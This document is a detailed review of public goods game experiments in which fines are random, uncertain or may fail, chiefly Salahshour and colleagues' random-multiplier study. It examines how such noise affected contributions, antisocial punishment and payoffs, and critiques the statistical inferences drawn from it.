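With four players and β = 0.2, the denominator is 0.4. If noise directly lowers each player's α by 1 unit, giving falls by 2.5 units, and the other 1.5 comes from players reacting to one another. Attributing the whole drop to each player's dislike of noise overstates that dislike by a factor of 2.5. Statistically controlling for the others' contributions doesn't give the full answer either, because noise changed those contributions.

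In their experiment, a chance event spread in this way. Fifty-two groups of three played for 30 rounds. In two of the three conditions, a lottery sometimes forced one member to give all 10 dollars, and the others were told when this happened. In the next round, the forced member chose to give about 0.26 dollars less than otherwise, and the other two gave about 0.20 dollars more, though the increase was only marginally significant. Average intended giving was 0.77 dollars higher in the groups with the lottery.

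The 120 people in the coin-toss groups therefore supply thirty independent observations. If the experimenter reshuffles the groups every round, each person's choices can affect everyone else's in the session, so a session of 24 people may count as one observation. Published analyses don't always account for this. Battiston and colleagues allowed for the links between each person's repeated choices but not for those between group members, so their estimates are probably less certain than they look. Dickinson and colleagues acknowledge that many would count only their eight sessions as independent observations, and they present their simple comparisons of individuals as only suggestive.

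### Programmed co-players and accidental contributions

The loop disappears if the other players can't react. In *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions*, Liddell and Kruschke (2014) had each student play with four automated players and built error into the contributions. They ran three experiments at Indiana University, with 160, 351 and 258 students.

Each player received 10 points a round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot was multiplied by 1.6, so each point contributed returned 0.32 points to every player. The computer then randomly added or subtracted 2, 3 or 4 points from each contribution, keeping the result between 0 and 10. Everyone saw both the intended and the actual contributions. Players could take points from one another, giving up a quarter of a point for each point they took away. In the first two experiments, every round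 included four types of automated player. For example, the first might intend to give 6 points and actually give 8, the second intend 4 and give 6, the third intend 4 and give 2, and the fourth intend 6 and give 4. A student who fined the fourth player more readily than the second was punishing bad luck, because the fourth had intended to give more.

Only the student could punish for 22 rounds, and for another 22 the automated players also issued fines, based on how far a person's actual contribution fell short of the average. In the second experiment, the student could also exclude a player from the game at no cost, and a new automated player replaced them. Excluded students waited 15 seconds and joined a new group.

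Liddell and Kruschke estimated how strongly three things predicted whether a student would punish a player: the player's intended contribution, the player's actual contribution, and how much more the player had earned than the student. They scaled the three weights so that their squares add up to 1. The table shows the difference between the weights on intended and actual contributions, with the 95 percent interval in brackets.

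| Experiment | Who could punish | Fines: extra weight on the actual contribution | Exclusion: extra weight on the intended contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student only | 0.31 (0.10 to 0.53) | – |
| 1 | Everyone | 0.83 (0.66 to 0.99) | – |
| 2 | Student only | 0.25 (0.07 to 0.42) | 0.32 (0.11 to 0.54) |
| 2 | Everyone | 0.56 (0.43 to 0.68) | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.48) |

People fined others mainly according to what they gave, even though the screen showed what they had meant to give, but excluded them mainly according to what they had meant to do. Liddell and Kruschke had expected this, since exclusion loses a well-meaning partner for good. The stronger pattern when everyone punished could come from copying the automated players, who followed the same rules. But in the second experiment, most of it appeared in the first round of the second phase, before students had seen any automated punishment.

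The third experiment tested directly whether students copy how others punish. Half the students played with automated players that punished based on actual contributions, and half with players that punished based on intentions. Over the last 20 of 30 rounds, the fines students imposed looked much the same in both groups, but their exclusions shifted towards the rule their automated players used. This shift was not detectable in the first ten rounds.

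It also tested whether people fine unlucky group members for not giving a little extra to guard against accidents. For some students, the computer ignored the chosen amount half the time and drew a contribution at random, so giving extra offered no protection. These students still based their fines mainly on the actual contribution, and they fined as heavily as students who played with the ordinary kind of error. This is a problem for punishment in a noisy group, because fines fall on people who already accept the rule and could have done nothing differently.

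Students paid attention to whether fines worked. Two of the automated players started near 8 points, then raised their intended contribution by 2 after a fine and cut it by 2 otherwise. The other two stayed near 3 whatever happened. When a player meant to give 1, gave 2 and earned 8 points more than the student, the student was about 25 percentage points less likely to exclude a player who responded to fines than one who didn't. Students who didn't exclude the player were about 17 percentage points more likely to fine one who responded. Across the 20,640 combinations of contributions and earnings in the data, the difference in exclusion was clear in 26 percent and the difference in fining in 15 percent. Neither difference was ever clear in the opposite direction.

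### What programmed players leave out

Every student in these experiments counts as an independent observation, and the automated players let Liddell and Kruschke create situations that real groups might seldom produce. Unlucky people who resent their fines would probably fine back or stop giving, but an automated player that means to give 6 and gives 4 does not react this way, so the experiments cannot show cooperation breaking down through resentment. Accidents also occurred in every condition, and the analysis covers whom people punished, not how much they gave. The experiments therefore show how people treat errors, but not whether errors lower cooperation. The instructions said only that a contribution could come out "somewhat higher or lower" than intended, so students had to learn the odds by playing.

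The instructions told students that the other players might be people or automated. Liddell and Kruschke did not measure which the students believed, though most did not raise the subject afterwards. They argue that nobody would pay to fine a number generator. That argument is stronger for the first experiment, where fines changed nothing, than for the third, where a fine made a responsive player give 4 points more in the next round than they otherwise would have. This returned 1.28 points to the student, and a one-point fine cost 0.25, so even someone who was sure the others were software would have had a reason to fine.

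People treat machines differently in some conditions. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) found in an online experiment with 1,198 people that participants were much more generous and reciprocal towards a machine when they knew that a person would receive its earnings. Nobody received the earnings of the automated players in Indiana. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) grouped three people with one programmed player, labelled as a human or as an AI, and found that the group's behavior predicted cooperation but the label did not. However, its participants saw only the group's total, and a punisher has to single someone out, so the label could matter more when people punish.

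Some researchers avoid the problem by not telling participants that the other players aren't live. Rodrigues, Leipold and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship of the source of punishment and personality traits*, invented the other players. Their participants contributed no more when they could spend their own money to fine others than when they couldn't fine at all, although that option usually raises contributions in live groups. *Mouse-tracking as a tool for investigating strategic behavior in Public Goods Game* (2025) used recorded decisions of earlier human players and began with a group video call so that participants would think they were playing live. Recorded decisions are more realistic than ones generated by a formula, but they also can't respond to what the participant does.

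### Fines set by rule or by lot

An experimenter can also automate the punishment while keeping the players human. This removes the effects of revenge, anger and hesitation over the cost of punishing, leaving only people's reactions to a fine whose probability they know.

Xiao and Houser (2006), in *Public Implementation Eliminates Detrimental Effects of Punishment on Human Cooperation*, put 96 students into groups of four for 30 rounds, with the same 10 units and return of 0.5 as in Ana's game. The groups stayed together, but players saw each round's contributions listed from highest to lowest, so nobody could follow a particular member across rounds. In the punishment conditions, each round had a 50 percent chance of a check. If there was a check, the lowest contributor lost 1 percent of that round's earnings for each unit they gave below the others' average. Someone who gave nothing while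 the others gave everything would lose 2.5 of 25 units if checked, half of the 5 units they saved by not contributing. When only the person fined learned about it, contributions stayed below those of groups without fines in every round, and players gave everything 3 percent of the time, against 34 percent without fines. When the whole group learned that one of its lowest contributors had been fined, but not who, contributions were above the no-fine level in 26 of the 30 rounds.

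Seeing fines might have led participants to overestimate how often they occurred. To test this, Xiao and Houser ran private fines again with a check in every round, which doubled the average fine and removed any uncertainty about whether a check would happen. Contributions hardly differed from those with private checks half the time, so misjudged odds are an unlikely explanation, though each condition had only six groups. The result is also relevant to designing experiments on failed sanctions, because who sees a fine can matter more than how often fines are imposed.

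When the lowest contributor is fined, each person's risk depends on what the others give. Dickinson and colleagues removed this dependence. Their 144 participants played in groups of three, and anyone who gave fewer than 5 of 10 tokens had a 50 percent chance of losing 5 tokens, whatever the others did. Giving 5 instead of nothing cost 2.5 tokens and avoided an average fine of 2.5, so a player who cared only about average earnings would be indifferent between them, and a player with even a mild dislike of risk would prefer giving 5. Participants who faced this lottery gave 3.88 tokens on average, while a second set who were exempt from it gave 1.51.

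Each exempt player also saw whether one particular person in another group had been fined. The two never played together, so the fine posed no threat to the observer and revealed nothing about the observer's own group. Among exempt players new to punishment, those who saw a fine still cut their giving by 0.62 tokens on average, while those who saw none barely changed theirs. Observers who could be fined initially gave more after seeing a fine. Both effects faded, and neither appeared among people who had already played a game with punishment. Experimenters who put the same people through several conditions therefore have to vary the order, as Dickinson and colleagues did.

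In *Using an exogenous mechanism to examine efficient probabilistic punishment*, Qin and Wang (2013) had a computer fine the lowest contributor by a fixed rule. The fine was either small and certain, medium with a 50 percent chance, or large with a 10 percent chance, and the expected fine was the same in all three cases. The 50 percent fine raised cooperation the most. Simple attitudes to risk don't explain this result, since people who dislike risk should fear the 10 percent fine most and people who like risk should fear the certain fine most. An experimenter who compared only the certain and 50 percent fines would have concluded that uncertainty makes punishment more effective.

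## A repeated experiment in which the size of the fine is random

In Qin and Wang's experiment a computer imposed the fines, so uncertainty could affect only how people responded to the threat. When players fine one another, uncertainty can also change whom they fine and how much they spend on fining. Salahshour and colleagues studied this in the game that Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dov play, and randomly varied how much each fine took from its target.

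### The set-up

The experiment ran online between March and July 2021, with players recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each round, players could spend up to 10 units on fining each of the others. The multiplier stayed at 3 in the control condition. In the other conditions, the computer drew it at random from a range centered on 3, with every value equally likely.

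| Condition | Multiplier | Standard deviation of the multiplier | Groups | Players giving 8 or more of 10 units | Payoffs compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 | 0 | 21 | 62% | – |
| Low noise | 2 to 4 | 0.58 | 20 | 35% | lower, p = 0.006 |
| Medium noise | 1 to 5 | 1.15 | 20 | 43% | lower, p = 0.004 |
| High noise | 0 to 6 | 1.73 | 19 | 31% | lower, p = 0.0008 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if noise made no difference at all.

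Salahshour and colleagues describe the four conditions by their "noise amplitude", σ, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Although σ usually denotes a standard deviation, here it is half the width of the range. The choice of scale doesn't alter their significance tests, but it matters when comparing their effects with another experiment's, because one step of amplitude adds only 0.58 to the standard deviation.

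The size of each fine was drawn separately. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each spend 2 units to punish Dov under high noise, he loses 18 units on average, but a small fine from Ben may offset a large one from Ana. The standard deviation of his total loss is 6 units, compared with more than 10 if one draw set all three fines. So the more people punish a player, the more predictable that player's loss is relative to its size.

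Players started with 200 units, worth a penny each, and fines came out of this running account. A heavy fine could therefore take more than the target had earned in that round, which avoids most of the bias that arises when a fine cannot exceed the round's earnings. Players played two practice rounds and 20 paid ones. They were not told how many rounds to expect, so they could not plan to stop cooperating in the last one.

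The groups almost certainly stayed together. According to the methods section, the computer sorted players into groups of four and then changed only the order in which they appeared on screen. The phrase "shuffled each round" in the results section could suggest regrouping, but Salahshour and colleagues also use each group's contributions in round 1 to predict its contributions in rounds 2 to 20, which makes sense only if the groups stayed the same. Dov could therefore resent his group as a whole, but he could not keep track of Ana from one round to the next.

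Of the 96 groups that finished, Salahshour and colleagues dropped 16 because members had repeatedly failed to respond. That left 80 groups, with 320 people from 41 countries. Losing a sixth of the groups could bias the comparison if random fines made people give up on the game, but the remaining groups are spread almost evenly over the conditions. If 24 groups finished in each condition, the control lost three and the high-noise condition lost five, a difference too small to bias the comparison much.

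### Less giving and more punishment

Players in the control groups earned an average of 10.1 units a round after fines and the cost of imposing them. Players under high noise earned 5.6, which is 45 percent less. Over 20 rounds, this gives a bonus of roughly £4.02 in the control groups and £3.12 under high noise, on top of a fixed payment of £3.75.

Noise also made people more likely to punish. In an average round, 35 percent of control players fined at least one other person, compared with 53 percent under high noise, and average spending on fines rose from 1.95 to 2.8 units per player. These averages suggest that only the frequency of punishment changed, since dividing spending by the share of players who punished gives about 5.6 units per punishing player in the control group and about 5.3 under high noise. Salahshour and colleagues, however, describe punishment as both more frequent and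 more intense.

Much of the extra punishment was antisocial, defined in the analysis as fining someone who gave more than the punisher. Spending on antisocial punishment rose from 0.42 to 0.93 units per player per round (p = 0.013), and its share of all punishment rose from about a fifth in the control groups to a third under high noise.

Players in every noisy condition were also more lenient towards the worst free riders. They were less likely than control players to fine someone who had given at least 8 units less than they had. This weakens deterrence even though the average multiplier is still 3. Suppose Dov saves 5 units by giving nothing instead of 10. If his group would fine him 6 units for giving nothing and not fine him for giving 10, he does better by giving. If the group would instead fine him 5.5 for giving nothing and 1 for giving 10, the difference is only 4.5, so he does better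 by giving nothing.

So the experiment doesn't contradict the calculation that mean-preserving noise leaves a risk-neutral player's best choice unchanged, because the noise changed how these punishers behaved.

### Where the money went

Each unit in the pot adds 1 to the group's total, and each unit spent on punishment removes 4 on average. Averaged over all players,

payoff = 10 + contribution − 4 × punishment spending

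The reported payoffs and spending then imply average contributions of 7.9 units in the control groups and 6.8 under high noise. That agrees well with the 7.7 and 6.6 that Salahshour and colleagues' own regression gives for rounds 2 to 20. The formula divides the loss as follows, in units per player and round:

| | Control | High noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at the start of the round | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
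| Gain from contributions | 7.9 | 6.8 | −1.1 |
| Loss from antisocial punishment | −1.7 | −3.7 | −2.0 |
| Loss from other punishment | −6.1 | −7.5 | −1.4 |
| Payoff | 10.1 | 5.6 | −4.5 |

About three quarters of the loss came from extra punishment and one quarter from lower contributions. This split is rough because the 0.85-unit rise in punishment spending has a standard error of about 0.5, so the loss from punishment could easily be two units larger or smaller. The split is also only an accounting one, since punishment and contributions can affect each other. A player who gives less because of noise may attract fines, which are counted as punishment losses, and a player who loses money to an undeserved fine may respond by giving less.

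A group earns more than it would by doing nothing only if its members give more than four times what they spend on fines. Four players who never gave or punished would have earned 10 units each. The control groups, with exact fines, earned 10.1, so they lost nearly all their gains from cooperation to punishment. Under high noise, players would have earned more if nobody had given or punished.

Real groups without punishment usually do better than that, at least for a while. Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups gave 37.5 percent of their tokens over ten rounds without punishment, and players here would earn about 13.8 units a round if they gave the same share. The comparison is loose because Fehr and Gächter's players met in a laboratory, played half as many rounds, and got back 0.4 per unit instead of 0.5. Salahshour and colleagues ran no groups without punishment, but Grechenig et al. did in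 their experiment on observation noise, so they could test whether people are better off when they can punish on unreliable information than when they can't punish at all.

The low payoff in the control groups also affects how to read the 45 percent. The game lasted twenty rounds, which is between the ten-round and fifty-round games of Gächter, Renner and Sefton. In those games, punishment raised earnings only in the fifty-round version, because people eventually stopped needing it. Salahshour and colleagues found that both prosocial and antisocial punishment declined during their game, so a longer game might also have reduced the losses from noise, but they did not test this.

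### Most of the drop came with the least noise

The share of players giving 8 units or more fell from 62 to 35 percent when the multiplier changed from exactly 3 to a random number between 2 and 4. The share was 43 percent with a somewhat wider range and 31 percent with a range three times as wide. Making fines random seems to have mattered much more than how random they were. Payoffs were also clearly lower even with the 2-to-4 range.

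Salahshour and colleagues instead report that the effects on contributions and punishment grow steadily with noise. In their linear regression across the four conditions, average contributions fall by 0.39 units for each step up in amplitude (p = 0.03). But the fitted line would also slope downward if contributions dropped once, between the control groups and the noisy conditions, and then stayed level. The regression also explains under 5 percent of the variation between groups, so groups in the same condition differed far more from each other than the conditions did.

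One reason to be careful with the step is that all three noisy conditions are compared with the same 21 control groups. If those groups happened to be unusually cooperative, noise of any size would look harmful. They don't seem to have been, since they gave about 79 percent of their money, compared with 85 percent in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups with punishment.

The other reason is the margin of error, which Salahshour and colleagues put at 5 percentage points for each share. One gets that figure by counting all 84 control players as independent observations. If the four members of each group always behaved alike, the true margin would be twice as large, and the 27-point gap between the control and low noise would be less than two standard errors. Real groups lie between these extremes, so the drop at the lowest noise is probably real, though less firmly established than the published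 margins suggest.

### Does antisocial punishment explain the lower giving?

Salahshour and colleagues argue that noise makes people punish contributors, and that contributors who get punished stop giving. They support this with a second regression of each group's contributions on noise amplitude, adding the group's round 1 contributions, its spending on prosocial punishment and its spending on antisocial punishment as predictors.

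| Effect on a group's average contribution | Noise only | With the added variables |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, per step of amplitude | −0.39 (0.18) | −0.24 (0.15) |
| Contribution in round 1, per unit | – | 0.42 (0.09) |
| Prosocial punishment, per unit spent | – | 0.42 (0.27) |
| Antisocial punishment, per unit spent | – | −0.90 (0.38) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. With the added variables, the effect of noise is no longer statistically significant, and Salahshour and colleagues conclude that noise works through punishment patterns. But the estimate only fell from −0.39 to −0.24, which leaves nearly two thirds of it, and the difference between the two estimates is smaller than either standard error. The effect went from just significant to just short of significance, which does not show that punishment patterns explain it.

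Part of the fall may be unrelated to punishment. The second regression also controls for what each group gave in round 1, after players had read the instructions and played two practice rounds. If the prospect of random fines had already made them give less, this control absorbs some of the effect of noise. Salahshour and colleagues do not report a regression that adds only antisocial punishment.

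The direction of causation is harder to establish. Antisocial punishment means punishing someone who gave more than the punisher, so it cannot occur in a group where everyone gives 10. If noise lowered giving for some other reason and players began to give unequal amounts, there would be more people to punish antisocially, and the regression would show the same negative association. Because contributions and punishment are both averaged over the whole game, the regression cannot show which changed first.

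The payoff regression cannot show why people punished. Adding the same variables shrinks the effect of noise from −1.5 units to −0.5 and raises the explained variation from 3 to 76 percent. But payoffs equal 10 plus contributions minus four times punishment spending, so any regression that includes punishment will predict payoffs well.

An experiment could test the explanation by letting players fine only those who gave less than they did, which would make antisocial punishment impossible. If random multipliers still lowered giving, something else must be the cause. If they no longer did, Salahshour and colleagues would have much better evidence for their explanation.

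### Gambling on a light fine

They offer two possible mechanisms. One is the temptation, which they derive from prospect theory, to gamble on a light fine.

This explanation fits badly with the size of the effect at low noise. Under the assumptions most favorable to it, Dov measures losses from his 25 units as an unpunished free rider, and the pain of a loss grows with its square root. With a multiplier between 2 and 4, Ana's 2 units take between 4 and 8 from him, which hurts as much as a certain loss of 5.94, compared with the certain fine of 6. A difference of 0.06 units, less than a tenth of a penny, can hardly explain why a quarter of the players stopped giving 8 or more. Under high noise the equivalent loss is 5.33, so randomness should weaken the fine more than ten times as much, but the share of high contributors is nearly the same.

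Gambling on a light fine could lead to more fines by producing more free riders, but it also does not explain why players became more willing to fine those who had given more than they themselves had, and less willing to fine the worst free riders. The regressions contain no measure of each player's attitude to risk, so Salahshour and colleagues cannot show that the risk-takers gave less. Risk may still have played some part under high noise.

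### Anger at heavy fines

The other mechanism is that an excessive fine can provoke spite. Salahshour and colleagues take the idea of a self-reinforcing outburst from Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, and suggest that noise may explain the link those three found between antisocial punishment and a weak rule of law.

The data give this account more support. Salahshour and colleagues analysed what led people to punish with a Tobit regression, a method for data that pile up at zero, as punishment does because many players spend nothing. It estimates a player's inclination to punish, which leads to spending only when it is above zero. Each step up in noise amplitude went with a 0.46-unit increase in the inclination towards antisocial punishment, which targets people who gave more. That increase was nine times its standard error. For prosocial punishment, which targets people who gave less, the estimate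 was 0.07 with a standard error of 0.05, which suggests little or no change. Salahshour and colleagues call this estimate marginally significant, but it would not be significant at the 10 percent level in an ordinary two-sided test.

The estimates use 5,995 observations from 80 groups, and the article mentions no correction for correlation between decisions within a group. The true standard errors are therefore probably larger than reported. The estimate for antisocial punishment is nine times its standard error, so only a large correction would put that result in doubt.

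The same regression shows that players punished more after others had punished them, but the effect is small. For each unit the others spent on fining a player, that player's inclination to punish in the next round rose by about 0.03 units. Even if the player retaliated against all three of the others, this would add at most 0.1 units of spending. Retaliation would sustain itself only if each unit of punishment provoked about one more, so revenge this weak would die out within a round or two.

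The result also does not show that noise makes people vengeful. The effect is nearly the same for prosocial punishment (0.033) and antisocial punishment (0.032), while spite should mainly produce antisocial punishment. Salahshour and colleagues estimate a single effect across all four conditions, so their regression cannot show whether a fine provoked more revenge when its size was random. The regression also measures punishment received by what the others spent, so it leaves out the random draws that should cause the anger, those that made a fine heavier than the punisher could have expected.

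The random draws would allow a much better test of whether heavy fines make people angry. Suppose others spend 2 units each on punishing Dov and Ben, and the draws take 11 units from Dov and 1 from Ben. Their groups disapproved of them equally, so the fines differ only by chance. If heavy fines do make people angry, people in Dov's position should punish more in the next round than people in Ben's, and should direct more of that punishment at people who gave more than they did. Salahshour and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they put their data online in January 2022, and anyone can run it if the file records each draw.

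The anger explanation also requires people to resent a heavy fine more than a light one appeases them, because half of all draws make a fine lighter than expected. That is plausible, but antisocial punishment was also higher under low noise, where a fine could be at most a third heavier than it would have been in the control groups.

Their broader suggestion, that people stop treating random fines as deliberate judgments, would explain a step better than either mechanism would, because even a narrow range of fines takes away some of the punisher's control. It is also the hardest to test with these data, because it concerns what players thought when they were fined.

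### Giving half

In the control groups, most players gave close to the full 10 units on average. With noise, many gave about 5 or 6. Salahshour and colleagues call this "hedging", meaning that players avoid committing to either full cooperation or free riding, and they see no clear economic reason for it.

Giving half makes little sense as protection against heavy fines. If the group fines people in proportion to what they hold back, Dov can avoid fines entirely by giving 10. Giving 5 would be the safe choice if those who gave most were fined about as often as those who gave least. Noise did raise punishment of high contributors, but in the regression, players who gave more still received less punishment of either kind, so a player worried about fines should have given more.

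Giving half is easier to explain as a response to the other players. Many people give roughly what they expect others to give, and someone who gives 5 when the others give 5 does not stand out and attracts few fines. A group can settle at half as easily as at the full amount. Fines would then still enforce a rule, but the rule would be to give half.

This can't be confirmed from the published figure, which shows each player's average over the whole game. A player with an average of 5 could have given 5 in every round, or everything until round 10 and nothing afterwards. The figure also doesn't show which players belonged to the same group. This matters because four players who all give 5 have a common standard, which may be a norm, while a group in which two give 10 and two give nothing has the same average but no common standard.

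The article's main claim is that noise in punishment weakens social norms. Salahshour and colleagues infer this from lower giving and more antisocial punishment. They did not measure what players expected of each other or thought people ought to do. Players who knew exactly what the norm was, but broke it because their group no longer punished free riders as reliably, would have behaved in much the same way.

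How people react to being fined would be more informative. If fines work through their cost, a player who loses 11 units should raise their contribution more than one who loses 1, when others spent the same amount punishing each of them. If the message matters more than the money, both should respond alike, and the harm from noise should come from everyone responding less than players in the control groups do. The article reports neither comparison.

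### Choosing between certain and random fines

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new, randomly assigned groups or published a reanalysis of its data. The economics index RePEc lists two articles that cite Salahshour and colleagues. One is about how central power shapes peer punishment and the other is about third-party judges in evolutionary games, so neither is a repeat.

The closest follow-up, the preprint *Risk and Retribution*, describes a public goods game in which participants repeatedly chose between two sets of rules. The fine was always 3 times what the punisher spent under one set, and a random multiple between 0 and 6 under the other, as in the high-noise condition. Most participants chose the random fines at first, but fewer did as the game went on, and by the end random fines tended to be the minority choice.

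Under the certain rule, contributions and payoffs were higher, and there was less punishment because there was less antisocial punishment. This closely matches the 2022 pattern, but it is weaker evidence about how noise affects people because participants chose their own rule. Prosocial and risk-averse people with strong norms about contributing were more likely to choose certainty. Some of the difference in contributions must therefore reflect who played under which rule, and a random multiplier would look harmful in this design even if it changed nobody's behavior.

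Random fines were popular at first, and people left only after they had learned how much less they earned under them. This suggests that people did not dislike unpredictable punishment from the outset, that the harm comes from what happens between players once the fines start, and that people do not foresee this harm. Similarly, Lo Iacono and colleagues found that in most of their laboratories, people who could choose whether to play with sanctions came to choose them.

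The preprint also examines why some people undermine sanctions, and identifies weak contribution norms, oversensitivity to being punished, and motives for punishing that are unrelated to enforcing cooperation. People bring these traits with them, and random fines may simply give them more opportunity to do harm.

Oberhauser, one of the three researchers behind the 2022 experiment, has since completed a dissertation on why norms fail. The University of Zurich's *Successful Dissertation Defense* summarizes it as showing that people break rules more readily when it is unclear whether the rules apply, with uncertain punishment as one of three settings. This is close to the idea of the fine as a message, but less close to the 2022 experiment, where the multiplier made only the size of the fine uncertain and the rules stayed clear.

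Salahshour and colleagues expect noise to do more damage where cooperation is harder to sustain, for example if the pot returned less to each member or the average multiplier were below 3. The deterrence condition gives some reason to agree. Dov's expected fine of 6 exceeds his gain from free riding by only one unit. A lower return or a weaker fine would use up that margin, and any change in whom people punish could then determine whether free riding is worthwhile. Salahshour and colleagues used only one return and one average multiplier, so they could not test this.

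They also suggest that less uncertainty about criminal sentences might help to sustain social behavior, although they note an earlier argument that uncertain punishment makes people more law-abiding. The payoff breakdown is a reason for caution about applying the experiment to criminal law. Most of the loss came from players paying to fine each other, often without good cause, and convicted people can't fine judges in return. Only the smaller part of the loss, the fall in contributions, could carry over to courts, and only insofar as it did not result from the same cycle of fines.

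## Experiments in which a sanction may fail or its outcome is a lottery

In the 2022 experiment every fine reached its target, and only its size was random. In Sousa's earlier experiment, each unit spent on punishment took 3 from the target if the fine went through, which happened 100, 80 or 20 percent of the time, depending on the condition. The 96 students played ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with eight groups in each condition. One draw from the bingo cage settled all of a group's fines for the round, so Ana's and Ben's fines on Dov would either both go through or both fail.

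### Fines that usually arrive and fines that seldom do

The table gives averages per player and round. Everyone started each round with 20 units.

| Chance that fines go through | Contribution | Earnings before punishment | Lost to fines and the cost of fining | Final earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.20 | 27.92 | 5.98 | 22.75 |
| 80% | 12.67 | 27.60 | 3.11 | 24.54 |
| 20% | 6.82 | 24.09 | 1.63 | 22.46 |

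The figures in the first row don't quite add up, perhaps because the losses column counts the full amount of some fines that the rules capped when a player's earnings reached zero.

Contributions barely differed between 100 and 80 percent enforcement, and in both conditions they rose as the game went on. At 20 percent enforcement, contributions fell from the second round onwards, and over the whole game players gave about half as much as those in the other conditions.

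Weak fines could explain this decline as well as uncertain ones. Each unit spent on punishment took an average of 3 units from its target when enforcement was certain, 2.4 when it was 80 percent likely and 0.6 when it was 20 percent likely. The variability was the same in both uncertain conditions. If a fine is imposed with probability p, the standard deviation of the loss per unit spent is 3 × √(p × (1 − p)), which is 1.2 for both 0.8 and 0.2. Cooperation held up when the average fine was 2.4 and decayed when it was 0.6, so weak fines were probably the main cause. This isn't certain, because people may respond to the standard deviation relative to the average fine, and that ratio was 0.5 at 80 percent and 2 at 20 percent.

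Punishers did not make up for weak enforcement. Each point that went through removed 4 units from the group, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. The losses in the table therefore imply that each player assigned about 2 points per round when enforcement was 20 percent likely, 1 when it was 80 percent likely, and between 1.3 and 1.5 when it was certain. At 20 percent, they would have needed to assign about 7 points to keep the average fine as high as under certain enforcement. The estimate of 2 is rough because it assumes that exactly a fifth of the draws let the fines through.

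In the 20 percent condition, players who gave at least 10 units less than the others' average received more punishment points than similar players in the other two conditions, especially in the middle rounds. Players who gave more than the average received hardly any. Sousa's regression shows less punishment in both uncertain conditions, but this may not contradict the pattern. The regression lets the response to a low contribution differ between conditions, so its lower figure may apply only to players who gave about as much as the rest.

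The timing of punishment suggests why people punished. In the first round, before any fine could have failed, players assigned 2.19 points on average under certain enforcement, 1.41 at 80 percent and 1.53 at 20 percent. Sousa's explanation is that showing toughness early is worth less if the fine may never arrive. In later rounds, players assigned more points to anyone who had escaped earlier fines through luck. At 20 percent, punishment also rose again in the last round, when it could no longer change anyone's behavior. Both patterns look like anger. The link with earlier escapes is the weaker evidence, because a group with one harsh member would assign many points in both early and late rounds even if nobody grew angrier.

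Punishers paid nothing for failed fines, but this explains little of the higher earnings at 80 percent. If they had paid for failed points in that condition, they would have earned only about 0.2 units less per round. They earned more because they assigned fewer points and still gave nearly as much, though the differences in earnings between conditions were not statistically significant.

Hiding the failures from their targets probably mattered more. When fines had a 20 percent chance of going through, a free rider whom the whole group had tried to fine saw the same screen 80 percent of the time as one whom nobody had tried to fine. The chance that no fine went through in the first three rounds was 0.8³, or about one half, so in around half of these groups free riders would have spent those rounds with neither a fine nor any sign of whether anyone disapproved.

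### A lottery in a game that people play once

Sousa set out partly to re-examine the finding in Walker and Halloran's *Rewards and Sanctions and the Provision of Public Goods in One-Shot Settings* (2004) that uncertainty about sanctions makes no significant difference when people play only once. Walker and Halloran varied whether a sanction was certain while keeping its expected size the same, which Sousa did not do. In their experiment, one token spent on punishment took from its target either 20 cents for certain, or 40 cents with probability one half and nothing otherwise.

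In *Essays on Institutions for Facilitating Cooperation in the Provision of Public Goods* (Halloran 2006), 48 students at Indiana University each made decisions in five situations: no sanctions, certain fines, uncertain fines, certain rewards, and uncertain rewards. They joined a new group of four in each situation and made all their contributions before anyone could fine or reward, so nobody could learn from being punished. Each had ten one-dollar tokens, and every token put in the pot returned 50 cents to each member. They also had ten 20-cent tokens for fining or rewarding.

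Players gave 53.3 percent of their money when there were no sanctions, 52.1 percent when fines were certain and 55.6 percent when fines were uncertain. They used about a fifth of their smaller tokens for punishment whether or not the fines were certain.

The certain fine had no effect either, because it was smaller than the gain from holding tokens back. Someone who gave one token less than the others' average saved 50 cents and received about 0.4 more punishment tokens, which cost them about 9 cents. With uncertain fines, the same shortfall drew about 0.9 punishment tokens, which cost 19 cents on average. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure that the two amounts differ, but both are far less than the 50 cents saved.

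Halloran suspected that the fines were too small and repeated the experiment in 2003 with 48 students. This time all sanctions were certain, and a token spent on punishment took either 20 or 40 cents. Players gave 57.7 percent of their money without sanctions, 60.6 percent with the small fine and 66.0 percent with the large one. Only the last increase was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and it was one of four comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated. But it suggests that large enough fines can raise contributions in a game played once.

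Duersch and Servátka (2009), in *Punishment with Uncertain Outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, made the size of the fine random. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Two cooperators earned 5 euros each, two defectors earned 2 euros each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned 8 euros while the cooperator earned nothing. Duersch and Servátka had 184 students at the University of Mannheim play only once because someone who fines many times can average out the risk. After playing, students in one condition could pay 1 euro to take 2 from their partner. In another, they could pay 1 euro to take either 1 or 3, depending on a coin toss.

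| Condition | Players | Cooperated | Punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 44 | 43.2% | – |
| Certain fine of 2 euros | 70 | 32.9% | 1 player |
| Fine of 1 or 3 euros | 70 | 44.3% | 8 players |

None of the differences in cooperation was statistically significant. This is not surprising, because a player who defected against a cooperator gained 3 euros and could lose only 2 on average, even if the partner was certain to punish, and hardly any partners punished. The experiment therefore doesn't show that cooperation withstands random fines, since even the certain fine wasn't sustaining cooperation.

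Whether chance affected punishment is less clear. Duersch and Servátka report that risk-averse people were equally likely to punish in both conditions, but eight people punished in the condition with chance and only one in the condition without it. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, and the paper's own regressions give 0.03 or 0.06, depending on which player characteristics they include. If the difference is real, chance made people more willing to punish, as it did in the 2022 experiment. Two of the eight fined a partner who had cooperated.

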